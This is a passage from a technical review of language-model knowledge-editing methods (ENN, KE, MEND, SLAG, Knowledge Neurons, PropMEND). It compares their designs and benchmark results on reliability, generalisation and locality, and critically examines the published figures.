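Sinitsin and colleagues tested editable training on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Each of their 1,000 edits gave one test image a random label, and they measured drawdown as the average absolute change in the error rate. With a normally trained classifier and the best of six optimisers, drawdown was 1.77 percentage points. Editable training reduced it to 0.86 points, and the classifier's error rate before editing stayed at 6.3%. Giving locality ten times as much weight reduced drawdown to 0.65 points but raised the error rate before editing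 to 7.2%.

ENN has practical drawbacks for large language models. It requires retraining the model before the first edit, and this can change the model's behaviour. The training also differentiates through the gradient steps of the edit, which takes so much memory that Mitchell and colleagues could not run ENN on their largest models.

### Single edits on large models

Mitchell and colleagues tested the T5 models on zsRE questions but gave the GPT models a different task, which they called Wikitext. The edit input is a passage from Wikipedia, and the target is a ten-token continuation sampled from distilGPT-2. To check whether an edit generalizes, they used the same passage with part of its beginning removed, rather than a rewording. This task shows whether an editor can make a model continue a passage in a chosen way, which may be easier or harder than correcting a fact.

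| Model and measure | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with KL penalty | KE | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion), edit success | 55% | 40% | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-Neo, rise in perplexity | 0.195 | 0.026 | 0.137 | 0.057 |
| GPT-J (6 billion), edit success | 80% | 36% | 1% | 88% |
| GPT-J, rise in perplexity | 0.125 | 0.109 | 0.068 | 0.031 |
| T5-XL (3 billion), edit success | 58% | 55% | 3% | 88% |
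| T5-XXL (11 billion), edit success | 87% | 85% | 4% | 89% |

MEND has the highest edit success on every model. On GPT-J it also has the smallest side effects, raising perplexity a quarter as much as fine-tuning does. On GPT-Neo, fine-tuning with a penalty changes the model's output on other text less than MEND does, but succeeds only half as often.

MEND's margin over fine-tuning is 30 points on T5-XL and 26 on GPT-Neo, but only 8 on GPT-J and 2 on T5-XXL. The paper's abstract calls MEND the only approach that effectively edits models with more than 10 billion parameters. The only model of that size in the table is T5-XXL, where fine-tuning reached 87%, so the results do not support the claim as worded. However, MEND was the only method that worked consistently across all four models, and it needed one step where fine-tuning could take up to 100.

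The T5 results also give little evidence of locality, because every editor, including plain fine-tuning, lowered accuracy on other questions by about 0.1 percentage points or less. Mitchell and colleagues' caveat about unfinished training applies to all these figures. The GPT results don't have this problem and are better evidence that MEND limits side effects.

KE almost never succeeded on these models, which matches Yao and colleagues' later result on GPT-J. KE does work on small models, so the comparison mainly shows that its design did not transfer to larger ones.

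The fine-tuning baseline in the table may be weaker than it could be. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) blame fine-tuning's poor reputation on the practice of training on each edit until it succeeds before moving to the next. They got much better results by going through all the edits repeatedly in small batches, as ordinary training does. This cannot help with a single edit, since there is only one example to train on. They also argue that editing studies have often fine-tuned badly chosen layers, usually ones inherited from earlier methods, and that criticism does apply here. Choosing the layers carefully might narrow MEND's lead on GPT-Neo and T5-XL, but the 2021 results don't show by how much.

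### Small models and the older editor

On small models, ENN was a serious rival.

| Editor | BERT-base on FEVER, edit success | distilGPT-2 on Wikitext, edit success | distilGPT-2, rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 76% | 29% | 0.938 |
| KE | 95% | 25% | 0.595 |
| ENN | 99% | 93% | 0.094 |
| MEND | over 99% | 86% | 0.225 |

On Wikitext, ENN's edit success was seven points higher than MEND's, and it raised perplexity less than half as much. On zsRE questions with BART-base, KE, ENN and MEND all reached at least 98%, so the results barely distinguish them. FEVER doesn't distinguish the top three much better, and about half of its targets should match the answer the model already gives.

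These results suggest that training the model itself for editing works at least as well as training a separate editor, when computing resources allow it. MEND, however, can edit an existing model without first changing its behaviour, and it works at model sizes where ENN runs out of memory.

### What each part of MEND contributes

To find out which parts of the design matter, Mitchell and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time. These are the results for distilGPT-2 on Wikitext:

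| Version of MEND | Edit success | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86% | 0.225 |
| No sharing between matrices | 86% | 0.195 |
| Only δ transformed | 80% | 0.445 |
| Only u transformed | 63% | 0.559 |
| No identity start | 27% | 0.898 |
| No normalisation | 2% | 0.370 |

Normalisation was essential on this task. Without it, the editor almost never produced the target but still disturbed other text more than the complete version did. Initialising the editor as a random function instead of the identity was nearly as harmful. Sharing parameters did not reduce edit success but slightly increased the side effects, a reasonable trade-off for a much smaller editor.

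The effect of these changes depends on the task. With BART-base on zsRE, none of them brought edit success below 94%, so the evidence for MEND's design decisions comes largely from one small model that continues passages of text.

In the worked example, all the locality came from changing u, but the experiment's rows for u and δ show that transforming δ alone gave better results on both measures than transforming u alone. Changing δ cannot alter the overlap between two inputs, but it can point the update in a direction that promotes the target and has little effect on the answers to other questions. The untransformed factor was still normalised, so the version that transformed only δ already had the mean subtracted from u. MEND's locality probably comes from both factors, and transforming both raised perplexity about half as much as transforming either one alone.

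### Beyond rewordings

A lookup table is a much simpler way to replace an answer. Sinitsin and colleagues call this manual cache a common workaround, but object that it fails when the input changes slightly. A more flexible cache could compare the model's hidden states instead of the exact words, and return the stored answer whenever a new question is similar enough to the edit input. This might do well on zsRE, where many rewordings differ from it by only a few words.

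This cache would wrongly return "Boris Johnson" for a question such as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" Mitchell and colleagues include this question among the inputs that the edit should affect, but the right answer is the United Kingdom. MEND can in principle handle such a question because it changes the model's weights. However, its standard training rewards the same target for every rewording and includes no examples in which the edit implies a different answer.

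Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, changed this objective. Their editor still transforms the gradient, but the gradient comes from a plain statement of the new fact, and L_edit measures the answers to questions that follow from that fact. If the statement names a new prime minister, for example, a question might ask what year that person was born. They compared PropMEND with the original method on Llama-3.2-1B and used GPT-4o-mini to score freely generated answers.

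| Method | Answer appears in the edit | Answer must be inferred | Answer should not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6% | 9.2% | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning all weights on the statement | 76.0% | 7.8% | 16.0% |
| MEND, standard settings | 64.5% | 8.2% | 23.6% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% | 35.4% |

The last column covers only questions whose answers do not appear in the edit, so the model has to infer them. Standard MEND was somewhat less successful than fine-tuning but preserved other answers better. Both methods left the model slightly worse at inference than before the edit, while PropMEND more than doubled the unedited model's score.

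Liu and colleagues also retrained standard MEND on PropMEND's training set and applied it to middle layers instead of the last three. It still scored 8.2% on questions that need an inference, while PropMEND scored 19.3% with the same layers. The difference must come mainly from the changed losses, because the editor's basic architecture and training set were the same. MEND's low score on these questions is therefore at least partly a result of the objective Mitchell and colleagues trained it on, and does not by itself show that transformed gradients can't extend an edit to facts that follow from it.

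However, the improvement depends heavily on the training examples. On a second dataset, about invented people and well-known places and things, PropMEND answered 64.0% of the questions correctly when its training had covered the same entities and relations, but only 17.7% when both were new. The editor seems to have learned to propagate edits through particular relations more than to apply new facts in general.

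Later methods have kept MEND's way of handling the gradient but changed how the editor is trained. *HiEdit* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning for long series of edits, still splits each gradient into two vectors and shares its editor between matrices of the same shape, with a scale and offset for each layer. *EMSEdit* (2025) describes two other methods that adapt MEND to more than one edit. MALMEN combines the changes for a large batch by solving a least-squares problem, and RLEdit trains its editor on a sequence, with a loss that covers recent edits as well as the current one. Standard MEND's loss doesn't cover earlier edits, and each training step starts again from the original model, so the editor isn't trained to preserve the edits it has already made.

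## SLAG: training an editor to make many updates in a row

Each edit slightly changes the model, so an editor trained like MEND has to work on a model increasingly different from the one it trained with. *Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested KE and MEND on a stream of errors and concluded that such editors are so closely tied to the initial model that they fail after several edits.

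SLAG (Sequential, Local, and Generalizing) addresses this problem by including series of edits in training. It is a training objective rather than a new architecture. Hase and colleagues used it to train KE's network, with some new choices of training examples. Yang and colleagues' survey describes SLAG as KE with added metrics for implied facts and for similar-looking facts that should stay the same, but this description omits the series of edits. The objective could in principle train another editor, such as MEND's, and Hase and colleagues call MEND's work on larger models complementary to their own.

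The conference version, *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models* (Hase, Diab and colleagues, 2023), has the same results as the 2021 version but changes one label, which affects how to read the ten-edit results below.

### KE's mask and shift

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, designed KE to turn a description of an edit into a weight change. The description consists of the edit input, the model's old answer and the target. KE joins the three texts and passes them to an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. A small feed-forward network condenses the result into a single vector. From this vector, further small networks calculate a mask A, a shift B and a gate η for each weight matrix W. The edit is then

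W → W + η (A ⊙ ∇W + B)

where ∇W is the fine-tuning gradient for the target. The mask determines how far each weight moves with or against its gradient. The shift adds a change that does not depend on the gradient, and the gate, a number between 0 and 1, scales the whole update.

A separate number for every entry of A and B would make the editor enormous, so KE builds each matrix from two vectors:

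A = softmax(a) bᵀ

B = softmax(c) dᵀ

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. The entries of b and d can be negative, so the mask can reverse the sign of the gradient. For a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, KE produces 3,073 numbers (four vectors and the gate) instead of more than a million.

The mask is closely related to MEND's reshaped gradient. For one token, ∇W is the outer product δuᵀ, and

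A ⊙ δuᵀ = (softmax(a) ⊙ δ)(b ⊙ u)ᵀ

so the mask rescales the entries of δ and u. In the earlier worked example, u was (1, 2) and δ was (0.5, −1). If softmax(a) = (0.5, 0.5) and b = (−2, 0), the masked gradient is −δ(1, 0)ᵀ, which again has no effect on the unrelated question with the layer input (0, 1). However, unlike MEND, KE has to calculate a and b from the wording of the edit, without access to u and δ, and it applies the same mask at every token position.

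KE depends on the gradient, but its updates do not closely follow the gradient's direction. Without the gradient, training was about ten times slower on FEVER, and success on zsRE never rose above 75%. The cosine between KE's finished updates and the gradient was about −0.02, compared with 0.45 for fine-tuning. De Cao and colleagues suggest that KE may have found directions that do less damage to other knowledge, but note that the cosine between vectors with so many entries tends to be near zero anyway.

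KE's training minimises the loss on the edit input, and optionally on paraphrases, while keeping the KL divergence on other inputs below a limit. Training starts with a loose limit and multiplies it by 0.8 whenever more than 90% of edits succeed. On zsRE, the retain rate was 98.7% when training limited the divergence and 46.7% when it limited the size of the weight change instead.

KE changed 94.65% of zsRE answers in one update when the targets came from the model's own beam search. When De Cao and colleagues repeated the update until the model gave the target answer, success rose to 99.23% and the retain rate fell by only about one point. They used this loop only in testing and left training with repeated updates to future work.

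### SLAG's changes to training on a single edit

SLAG brings the loop into training. If θ stands for all the weights of the model and g for the editor, one small step is

θ → θ + g(x, old answer, target, θ)

and a complete edit takes K such steps, with a new gradient each time. Hase and colleagues used up to five. On zsRE, raising K from 1 to 5 in testing improved success by more than three points, and using the same K in training added about half a point. Most of the benefit therefore came from repeating the update, which KE could already do without any change to its training.

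The later *EMSEdit* also uses several steps in both training and testing, and it trains a separate hypernetwork for each step in sequential editing. Adding steps can lower reliability. In a series of 400 batches of 30 zsRE edits on LLaMA-3, reliability was 95.6% with two steps per batch but only 55.2% with four.

SLAG also replaces the beam-search targets that KE and MEND use in training. Its target is the true answer when the model answers a question wrongly, and a random answer from the training data when the model is already right. In tests by Hase and colleagues, editors trained with SLAG's targets had a 94.46% success rate at correcting wrong zsRE answers, compared with 91.19% for editors trained with beam-search targets. Accuracy on other questions also fell slightly less with SLAG's targets. The choice of test targets separately affects the scores.

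The loss for a single edit has five terms:

L = λ₁L_edit + λ₂L_para + λ₃L_ent + λ₄L_neutral + λ₅L_random

The table shows what each term covers when the edit concerns the statement "A viper is a vertebrate".

| Term | Example | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | A viper is a vertebrate. | The target |
| Paraphrase | Vipers are vertebrates. | The same target |
| Entailed | A viper has a brain. | The answer that follows from the target |
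| Local neutral | A viper is venomous. | No change |
| Random | Chile is a country. | No change |

The first three terms are ordinary losses, and the last two are KL divergences between the model's predictions before and after the edit. The random inputs are the other examples in the same training batch, so they need no special preparation. The other kinds of data are scarcer. Of the four datasets Hase and colleagues used, only Wikidata5m has local neutral facts and only LeapOfThought has entailed facts.

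Hase and colleagues gave equal weight to all the loss terms they used. In a weighted sum, a large enough improvement in the edit loss can offset damage to other answers. KE's training instead sets a limit on the divergence and automatically adjusts how strongly that limit is enforced.

### Ten edits in one training example

For the sequential part of the objective, training applies r edits one after another and adds up their losses:

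L_SLAG = L₁(θ₁) + L₂(θ₂) + … + Lᵣ(θᵣ)

Here θᵢ is the model after the first i edits, and Lᵢ is the five-term loss for edit i. The settings for zsRE and Wikidata5m are K = 5 and r = 10, so the model takes 50 small steps in a row. The editor therefore trains on gradients from models that already contain up to nine other edits. On FEVER and LeapOfThought, Hase and colleagues used K = 1 for series of ten edits, so those models take ten steps.

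This would normally need a lot of memory. The tenth loss depends on the editor's parameters through the tenth edit but also through the nine before it, since they produced the weights from which the tenth edit starts. To account for all these effects, the software would have to keep the intermediate results of all 50 steps. SLAG avoids this with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating gradients:

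θᵢ = stop(θᵢ₋₁) + (weight change for edit i)

Each loss then adjusts the editor only through the most recent step. The software can process each edit's loss and discard the intermediate results before moving to the next edit, so memory use stays constant however large r is. Memory use still grows with K, although Hase and colleagues note that the same method could avoid this growth too but would require more computation.

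The drawback of this saving is that if the first edit makes the tenth harder, the training signal does not connect the two. The sum, as written, also measures each edit only immediately after the editor makes it, so no term measures whether the first edit still works after the tenth. SLAG therefore trains an editor to change a model that already contains edits, but does not directly train it to preserve those edits.

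In *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later filled the second gap with RLEdit, which uses a loss on recent edits. Training on a series of edits still has limits, since *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) finds RLEdit less effective when edits come strictly one at a time.

SLAG's editor is about three-quarters the size of the model it edits. It has 92 million parameters for RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million, and 105 million for BART-base, which has 139 million. De Cao and colleagues' KE editor for BART-base was smaller, at 67 million. Unlike an ordinary optimiser, SLAG's editor must be trained before it can make edits. On one graphics processor, training with ten edits in a row took 7 hours for zsRE and 12.5 hours for Wikidata5m. Training on single edits took longer, 9.5 and 16 hours, perhaps because it involved more frequent evaluation.

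The editor also needs many training examples. Success on zsRE rose steadily as the training set grew to its full size of about 120,000 questions. Hase and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a user has to supply a large training set even to make a few edits.

### Single edits compared with KE and ordinary optimisers

Hase and colleagues tested the editors on correcting wrong answers, using five models per dataset, each with a different random seed. They also tuned three types of ordinary optimiser for comparison. SGD, the simplest, worked best on zsRE and Wikidata5m. They gave it ten steps and let it change every weight in the model, while KE and SLAG change only the attention and feed-forward matrices.

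| Dataset and editor | Target given for edit input | Same answer for rewordings | Retain rate, random data | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, SGD | 99.36% | 94.44% | 74.73% | −0.43 |
| zsRE, KE | 84.73% | 89.26% | 71.55% | −2.19 |
| zsRE, SLAG | 94.29% | 94.71% | 80.48% | −0.29 |
| Wikidata5m, SGD | 98.05% | 68.78% | 58.62% | −1.97 |
| Wikidata5m, KE | 74.57% | 58.05% | 53.58% | −3.03 |
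| Wikidata5m, SLAG | 87.59% | 80.70% | 63.51% | −1.71 |

SLAG improves on KE in every column. It changes fewer other answers than SGD but fails more often on the edit input itself, by about 5 points on zsRE and 10 on Wikidata5m. On rewordings, it beats SGD only on Wikidata5m, by 12 points.

The sources of SLAG's improvement over KE are not entirely clear. On zsRE, SLAG's success rate is 9.6 points higher. In Hase and colleagues' separate tests, the training targets account for about 3.3 points and the number of steps for 3.5. KE may already have used repeated steps in testing, in which case the number of steps explains only half a point. Each test used one random seed, and the effects need not add up.

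KE did much better in De Cao and colleagues' own experiments, with a zsRE retain rate of 98.73%, compared with 71.55% in the table. The two teams used different targets and trained KE for very different lengths of time. De Cao and colleagues made up to 200 passes through the data, which took about three days on four graphics processors, while Hase and colleagues made five. Differences in how they measured retention probably don't explain the whole gap, because ordinary fine-tuning of all layers gave similar retain rates in both papers (67.55% and 74.73%). The comparison between KE and SLAG is fair in that both editors had the same short training, but it may underestimate what KE can do.

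On Wikidata5m, all three editors preserved fewer local neutral predictions than random ones: 47.85% for SLAG, 41.46% for SGD and 40.84% for KE. SLAG is thus the most local of the three, although more than half of the model's other answers about the person still change. (The running text of both versions of the paper gives SLAG's retain rate on random data as 61.51%, but the difference of 15.66 points that it reports fits only the 63.51% in the table.)

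SLAG edits also made answers much more consistent across paraphrases. On Wikidata5m questions that the model had answered wrongly, it gave the same answer to two paraphrases 24.7% of the time before the edit and 84.6% afterwards. Agreement after the edit depended moderately on earlier consistency, at 90.1% for facts with fully consistent answers beforehand and 77.1% for facts with no agreement. Success on the edit input itself was unrelated to earlier consistency.

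The methods barely differed on single edits with the true-or-false datasets, FEVER and LeapOfThought. Every method succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on both. On LeapOfThought, 75.5% of the answers implied by the new fact were correct after a SLAG edit, compared with 72.5% after SGD, a difference well within the margin of error.

On FEVER, the tuned optimiser unexpectedly improved accuracy on other claims slightly. Hase and colleagues suspect this is because 73% of the training claims are true but only 50% of the test claims are. A model trained on this data probably answers "true" too often, so an edit that pushes it towards "false" can improve its score on the test set. On development data with the same proportion of true claims as the training set, the optimiser lowered accuracy by 0.18 points.

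### Ten edits in a row

In the harder test, Hase and colleagues made ten edits before measuring anything. They compared the tuned optimisers with two learned editors, one trained on single edits and the other on series of ten.

| Dataset and editor | Target given for edit input | Retain rate, random data | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, SGD | 82.71% | 40.49% | −2.38 |
| zsRE, trained on single edits | 0.10% | 0.05% | −20.98 |
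| zsRE, trained on ten | 87.57% | 47.19% | −1.74 |
| Wikidata5m, SGD | 56.82% | 26.37% | −3.96 |
| Wikidata5m, trained on single edits | 0% | 0% | −10.05 |
| Wikidata5m, trained on ten | 58.27% | 27.76% | −3.62 |
| FEVER, AdamW | 92.81% | 91.86% | +1.16 |
| FEVER, trained on single edits | 74.13% | 39.86% | −27.13 |
| FEVER, trained on ten | 91.27% | 70.30% | −11.96 |
| LeapOfThought, SGD | 100% | 82.62% | −4.93 |
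| LeapOfThought, trained on single edits | 96.14% | 72.45% | −15.03 |
| LeapOfThought, trained on ten | 100% | 74.02% | −13.03 |

The 2021 version labels the editor trained on single edits SLAG with r = 1, while the 2023 version labels it KE and reports identical results. If the 2021 label is right, the editors being compared differ mainly in the length of the series they trained on. If the 2023 label is right, the loop and the targets could also contribute to the difference. The length of the training series is probably the main cause, because a figure that Hase and colleagues kept in the 2023 version compares SLAG editors with r = 1 and with matching r, and shows the same steep decline.

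On zsRE, the editor trained on single edits reduced the model's accuracy from 21.01% to 0.03% and changed almost every answer. Li and colleagues attribute such failures to the training examples all coming from one model with fixed weights. The editor learns which weight change suits which gradient in that model, and this relationship stops holding once the weights change. Any error in one edit then makes the next edit worse, and taking several steps per edit gives errors many chances to build up.

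The same editor's success rate on FEVER is much higher, at 74%, but may not reflect any real corrections, because the edited model probably answered "false" to almost every claim. Half of the test claims are true, so a model that always answered "false" would have an accuracy of 50%, close to the 51% measured after editing. It would also keep only the answers that were already "false". If those made up 39.86% of the original answers, the retain rate in the table, then the original model's accuracy of 78.29% implies that about 73% of its errors were false claims it had called true. Always answering "false" would correct exactly those errors, for a success rate of about 73%, close to the measured 74%.

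Training on ten edits prevented the collapse on zsRE and Wikidata5m. On zsRE, SLAG then beat SGD by 4.9 points on edit inputs and 1.4 points on rewordings (92.20% against 90.81%). On Wikidata5m, SLAG and SGD were nearly level on edit inputs, but SLAG led by 11 points on rewordings (65.51% against 54.49%).

SGD was at a disadvantage in this comparison because Hase and colleagues tuned it on single edits and list no separate settings for ten, while they trained the SLAG editor on series of ten. Smaller or fewer steps might work better for a series, so retuning could have closed the five-point gap. The results show that sequential training keeps a learned editor from failing over a series of edits, but they are weaker evidence that a learned editor is the best choice.

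The ordinary optimisers did clearly better than SLAG on the true-or-false datasets. After ten edits on FEVER, AdamW left 91.86% of other answers unchanged, compared with 70.30% for SLAG. SLAG's accuracy fell by 12 points, while AdamW's rose by one. On LeapOfThought, SGD and SLAG both always produced the target, but SGD lost 8 points less accuracy and did better on implied facts (61.34% correct against 50.46%). These tasks have only two possible answers, so a small general shift towards "true" or "false" can change many answers at once. A series with more corrections in one direction than the other could easily cause such a shift.

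Even the best results after ten edits are poor for practical use. On zsRE, one correction in eight failed and more than half of the other answers changed. On Wikidata5m, SLAG left only 7.36% of local neutral predictions (other answers about the people concerned) unchanged, and SGD left 6.40%.

A single SGD edit on zsRE changes about a quarter of other answers. If every edit changed a new random quarter, only about 5% of answers would remain unchanged after ten edits, but 40% did. Successive edits must often change the same unstable answers, which fits Hase and colleagues' graphs of which edits change which answers.

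### The terms missing from the final editors

SLAG's loss can include five terms, but most of the editors in the tables used only two. Hase and colleagues chose the terms for each dataset by performance on development data. For FEVER, LeapOfThought and zsRE they kept only the edit and random terms, and for Wikidata5m they added the paraphrase term. None of the final editors used the entailed or local neutral term.

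Without the random term, every single edit on FEVER still succeeded, but the retain rate dropped from 98.27% to 40.42% and accuracy fell by 27 points, to about the level of guessing. The editor had presumably learned to push the model towards the target on every claim.

The other terms had mixed effects. These are the results for single edits on Wikidata5m, with one random seed:

| Terms in the loss | Target given for edit input | Same answer for rewordings | Local neutral retained | Random data retained |
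|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and random | 88.67% | 64.12% | 49.78% | 71.04% |
| With paraphrase | 87.46% | 81.06% | 47.15% | 63.02% |
| With local neutral | 87.73% | 59.75% | 60.49% | 72.69% |
| With both | 87.02% | 81.18% | 56.86% | 68.42% |

The paraphrase term raised agreement on rewordings by 17 points on Wikidata5m. Without it, SLAG would have done worse on rewordings than SGD, which reached 68.78% with no training. The term also lowered retention on random data by eight points, probably because an editor that has to change the answer to more wordings of a question also changes more answers to neighbouring questions.

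On zsRE, the paraphrase term left agreement on rewordings at 94.4% and reduced the retain rate from 82.0% to 75.2%. The rewordings in zsRE may be similar enough to the edit inputs that an edit carries over without special training. But including paraphrases in training helped KE in De Cao and colleagues' experiments, raising success from 86.5% to 91.2% on machine-generated zsRE rewordings and from 82.7% to 95.3% on FEVER rewordings.

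The entailment term did not improve accuracy on implied statements in LeapOfThought, which was 76.43% without it and 71.87% with it, a difference within the margin of error. The test was weak because few edits could use the term. A LeapOfThought statement follows only if the fact behind it is true, so the term applied only to edits from "false" to "true", which made up less than 10% of a small training set. Hase and colleagues repeated these examples to give them more weight, but this added no new facts. PropMEND's later success in training on implied answers suggests that the idea works better with suitable data.

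"Generalizing" is therefore accurate for rewordings, but SLAG's objective caused that generalisation only on Wikidata5m. The results provide no evidence that the objective helps with implied facts.

"Local" describes the published editors less well, because the only facts they were trained to preserve were random ones. Adding the local neutral term to the paraphrase term raised local neutral retention by almost ten points and retention on random data by five, while lowering success on edit inputs by less than half a point. It is hard to understand why the final Wikidata5m editor omits it. Hase and colleagues' selection score averages update success, local neutral retention and the change in accuracy. Calculated from the figures in the table, that score is higher for the editor with both terms, 46.4 to 43.3, though the development data may have ranked them differently. The local neutral retention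 of 47.85% reported for single edits thus understates how local a SLAG editor can be. Hase and colleagues did not report whether the term would also help after ten edits, when the final editor preserved only 7.36% of local neutral facts.

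## Reliability and locality of the three methods compared

No published experiment appears to have run Knowledge Neurons, MEND and SLAG on the same model and dataset. Some experiments have tested both Knowledge Neurons and MEND, but surveys up to 2026 mention SLAG only as an extension of KE and do not test it. Knowledge Neurons and MEND can therefore be compared directly with each other, but only indirectly with SLAG.

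### Knowledge Neurons and MEND in shared tests

Yao and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and T5-XL (3 billion). Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *EasyEdit*, presented a software library that runs many editing methods through one interface, and used it to test them on LLaMA-2 (7 billion). These are the results for single edits:

| Model and test set | MEND, reliability | MEND, locality | Knowledge Neurons, reliability | Knowledge Neurons, locality |
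|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, zsRE | 98.15% | 97.39% | 11.34% | 90.03% |
| T5-XL, zsRE | 78.80% | 98.45% | 22.51% | 16.43% |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 73.80% | 93.75% | 1.66% | 58.28% |
| T5-XL, CounterFact | 81.40% | 91.58% | 47.86% | 57.10% |
| LLaMA-2, zsRE | 94.24% | 97.04% | 28.95% | 65.43% |

MEND scores higher than Knowledge Neurons in every row, by 34 to 87 points on reliability and 7 to 82 on locality. Teacher forcing probably inflates some of these scores, but it applies to both methods and is unlikely to explain gaps this large. It could even make Knowledge Neurons look more effective than it is. An unedited Llama-3 model scored 38% on zsRE under the usual token-by-token scoring, so Knowledge Neurons' 29% on LLaMA-2 may be no better than making no edit.

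The tests were not entirely fair to Knowledge Neurons. Dai and colleagues designed it for one-word answers and facts with many wordings, while many zsRE answers have several tokens and the questions have few rewordings. Yao and colleagues also used a re-implementation, which they describe both as adding scaled word embeddings to the value slots, as the original does, and as doubling the neurons' activations. Doubling the activations of neurons that support the old answer would work against the edit. Still, the original method succeeded in only 34% of cases on BERT, so a better implementation would probably not close the gap.

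The two papers do not independently confirm each other either, because they share six authors and EasyEdit includes the code for Yao and colleagues' experiments.

Oddly, MEND did better on rewordings than on the edit input itself on T5-XL, scoring 89.8% against 78.8% on zsRE and 93.4% against 81.4% on CounterFact. This may be because MEND's training rewards the target only on a rewording. On GPT-J, the two scores were nearly equal.

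### Side effects per successful edit

On zsRE with GPT-J, KE scores 94.18% on locality but only 6.60% on reliability, so the two measures should be read together. Knowledge Neurons also has high locality and low reliability on this test.

One rough way to combine the two measures is to divide the share of unrelated answers that an edit changes by the share of edits that succeed:

side effects per success = (100% − locality) / reliability

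For KE, the percentage of unrelated answers changed divided by the percentage of edits that succeeded is 5.82 / 6.60, or 0.88. If a user tried edits one at a time, each on a fresh copy of the model, and checked 100 unrelated questions after each attempt, about 88 answers would change in total for every edit that worked. The total for Knowledge Neurons is also 88, because its higher success rate offsets its locality being four points lower. For MEND, the total is about 3.

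On T5-XL, Knowledge Neurons changed about 371 unrelated answers per successful edit, compared with 2 for MEND. The average Knowledge Neurons edit changed 84% of unrelated answers, and more than three-quarters of the edits missed their target. Yao and colleagues had fine-tuned this T5-XL model on Natural Questions, the source of the unrelated questions, so the edits must have disrupted answers the model had recently learned.

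### MEND's locality on closer questions

MEND's locality of 97% or 98% on zsRE is for questions that have nothing to do with the edit. Yao and colleagues also ran three stricter tests on GPT-J:

| Test | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the edited subject | 73.50% | 78.94% | 86.78% |
| Unrelated question after the edited statement | 32.96% | 50.35% | 60.47% |
| Commonsense reasoning task | 48.86% | 52.12% | 74.62% |

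About a quarter of other facts about the subject changed after a MEND edit. The second row is harder to interpret, because a statement placed in front of a question can sway an unedited model too. The last row is the most worrying, because MEND seems to have lowered the model's score by roughly 26 points, compared with about 75% for methods that leave the original weights unchanged. If this came from one edit, as most results in that part of the paper do, tests using questions from Natural Questions failed to detect a large side effect.

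*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the paper that introduced ROME, tested neighbouring subjects instead. Its scores for CounterFact compare the probabilities of the false target and the true answer. On GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), MEND gave these results:

| Prompt | Desired result | How often | Average lead of the false target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit input | False target more probable | 99.1% | 70.9 points |
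| Rewordings | False target more probable | 65.4% | 12.2 points |
| Similar subjects | True answer more probable | 37.9% | 11.6 points |

After an edit, the false target was more probable than the true answer for 62% of the similar subjects. Some of these errors may predate the edit, because the unedited GPT-2 XL does not get every fact in CounterFact right. But the last column points to a more basic weakness, because the target's average lead was almost the same for similar subjects as for rewordings. The edited model therefore hardly distinguished between questions the edit should affect and questions it should leave alone. The paper concludes that editors such as KE and MEND make the model repeat the new statement without generalising it properly. Fine-tuning had worse locality. On GPT-J it always made the target more probable, but it also gave the wrong result for nearly 90% of similar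 subjects.

These results seem to conflict with the 93.75% locality that Yao and colleagues report for MEND on CounterFact. The models differ, but the different measures probably explain more of the discrepancy. Yao and colleagues count how many predictions stay the same after an edit. GPT-J was not trained to answer questions, so its top prediction may often be a common word that is neither the true answer nor the target. That word can remain the top prediction even when the edit makes the target more likely than the true answer.

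The weakness on similar subjects also fits MEND's training, which protects only randomly chosen questions.

### Placing SLAG through KE

The SLAG and MEND papers both test KE on zsRE questions with BART-base, so the two methods can be compared indirectly through KE. SLAG might seem the better editor if it beats KE by more than MEND does.

| Editor | Edit success, Mitchell and colleagues | Success on the edit input, Hase and colleagues |
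|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96% | 99.36% |
| KE | At least 98% | 84.73% |
| MEND | At least 98% | – |
| SLAG | – | 94.29% |

Using KE as the common baseline puts SLAG ahead of MEND, since SLAG beats KE by almost 10 points while MEND and KE are about level. Using fine-tuning as the baseline would instead put MEND ahead by about 7 points, since MEND beats fine-tuning by at least 2 points and SLAG loses to it by 5. These comparisons contradict each other, and there is no good reason to prefer either baseline.

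Much of the difficulty in comparing the methods comes from KE's scores, which differ between the two papers by at least 13 points, more than SLAG's advantage over KE. Hase and colleagues set harder targets (true answers instead of the model's own candidates), trained KE only briefly, and scored the edit input separately from its rewordings. The harder targets may have lowered KE's score by more than the 3 points they took off a SLAG editor's, because KE had trained on candidate answers. The test comparing MEND with KE could not have shown a large difference between them, because both scored so close to 100%.

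Locality is even harder to compare because Mitchell and colleagues report drawdown but not how many answers changed. MEND's small drawdown could hide as many changed answers as SLAG's did.

SLAG's retain rate of 80% is also not comparable with MEND's locality of 97% on zsRE. SLAG's figure was measured on other zsRE questions, most of which the model answered wrongly and therefore unstably, while MEND's was measured on Natural Questions with models 20 to 50 times larger. Ordinary fine-tuning retained 75% in SLAG's test, so SLAG was only about 6 points better. In Yao and colleagues' zsRE tests, MEND's lead over fine-tuning was 9 points on T5-XL and 60 on GPT-J, although they fine-tuned only one layer and did nothing to limit the change. These comparisons favour MEND, but they use different kinds of fine-tuning, so they cannot establish which method has better locality.

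### Much lower scores for MEND in 2026

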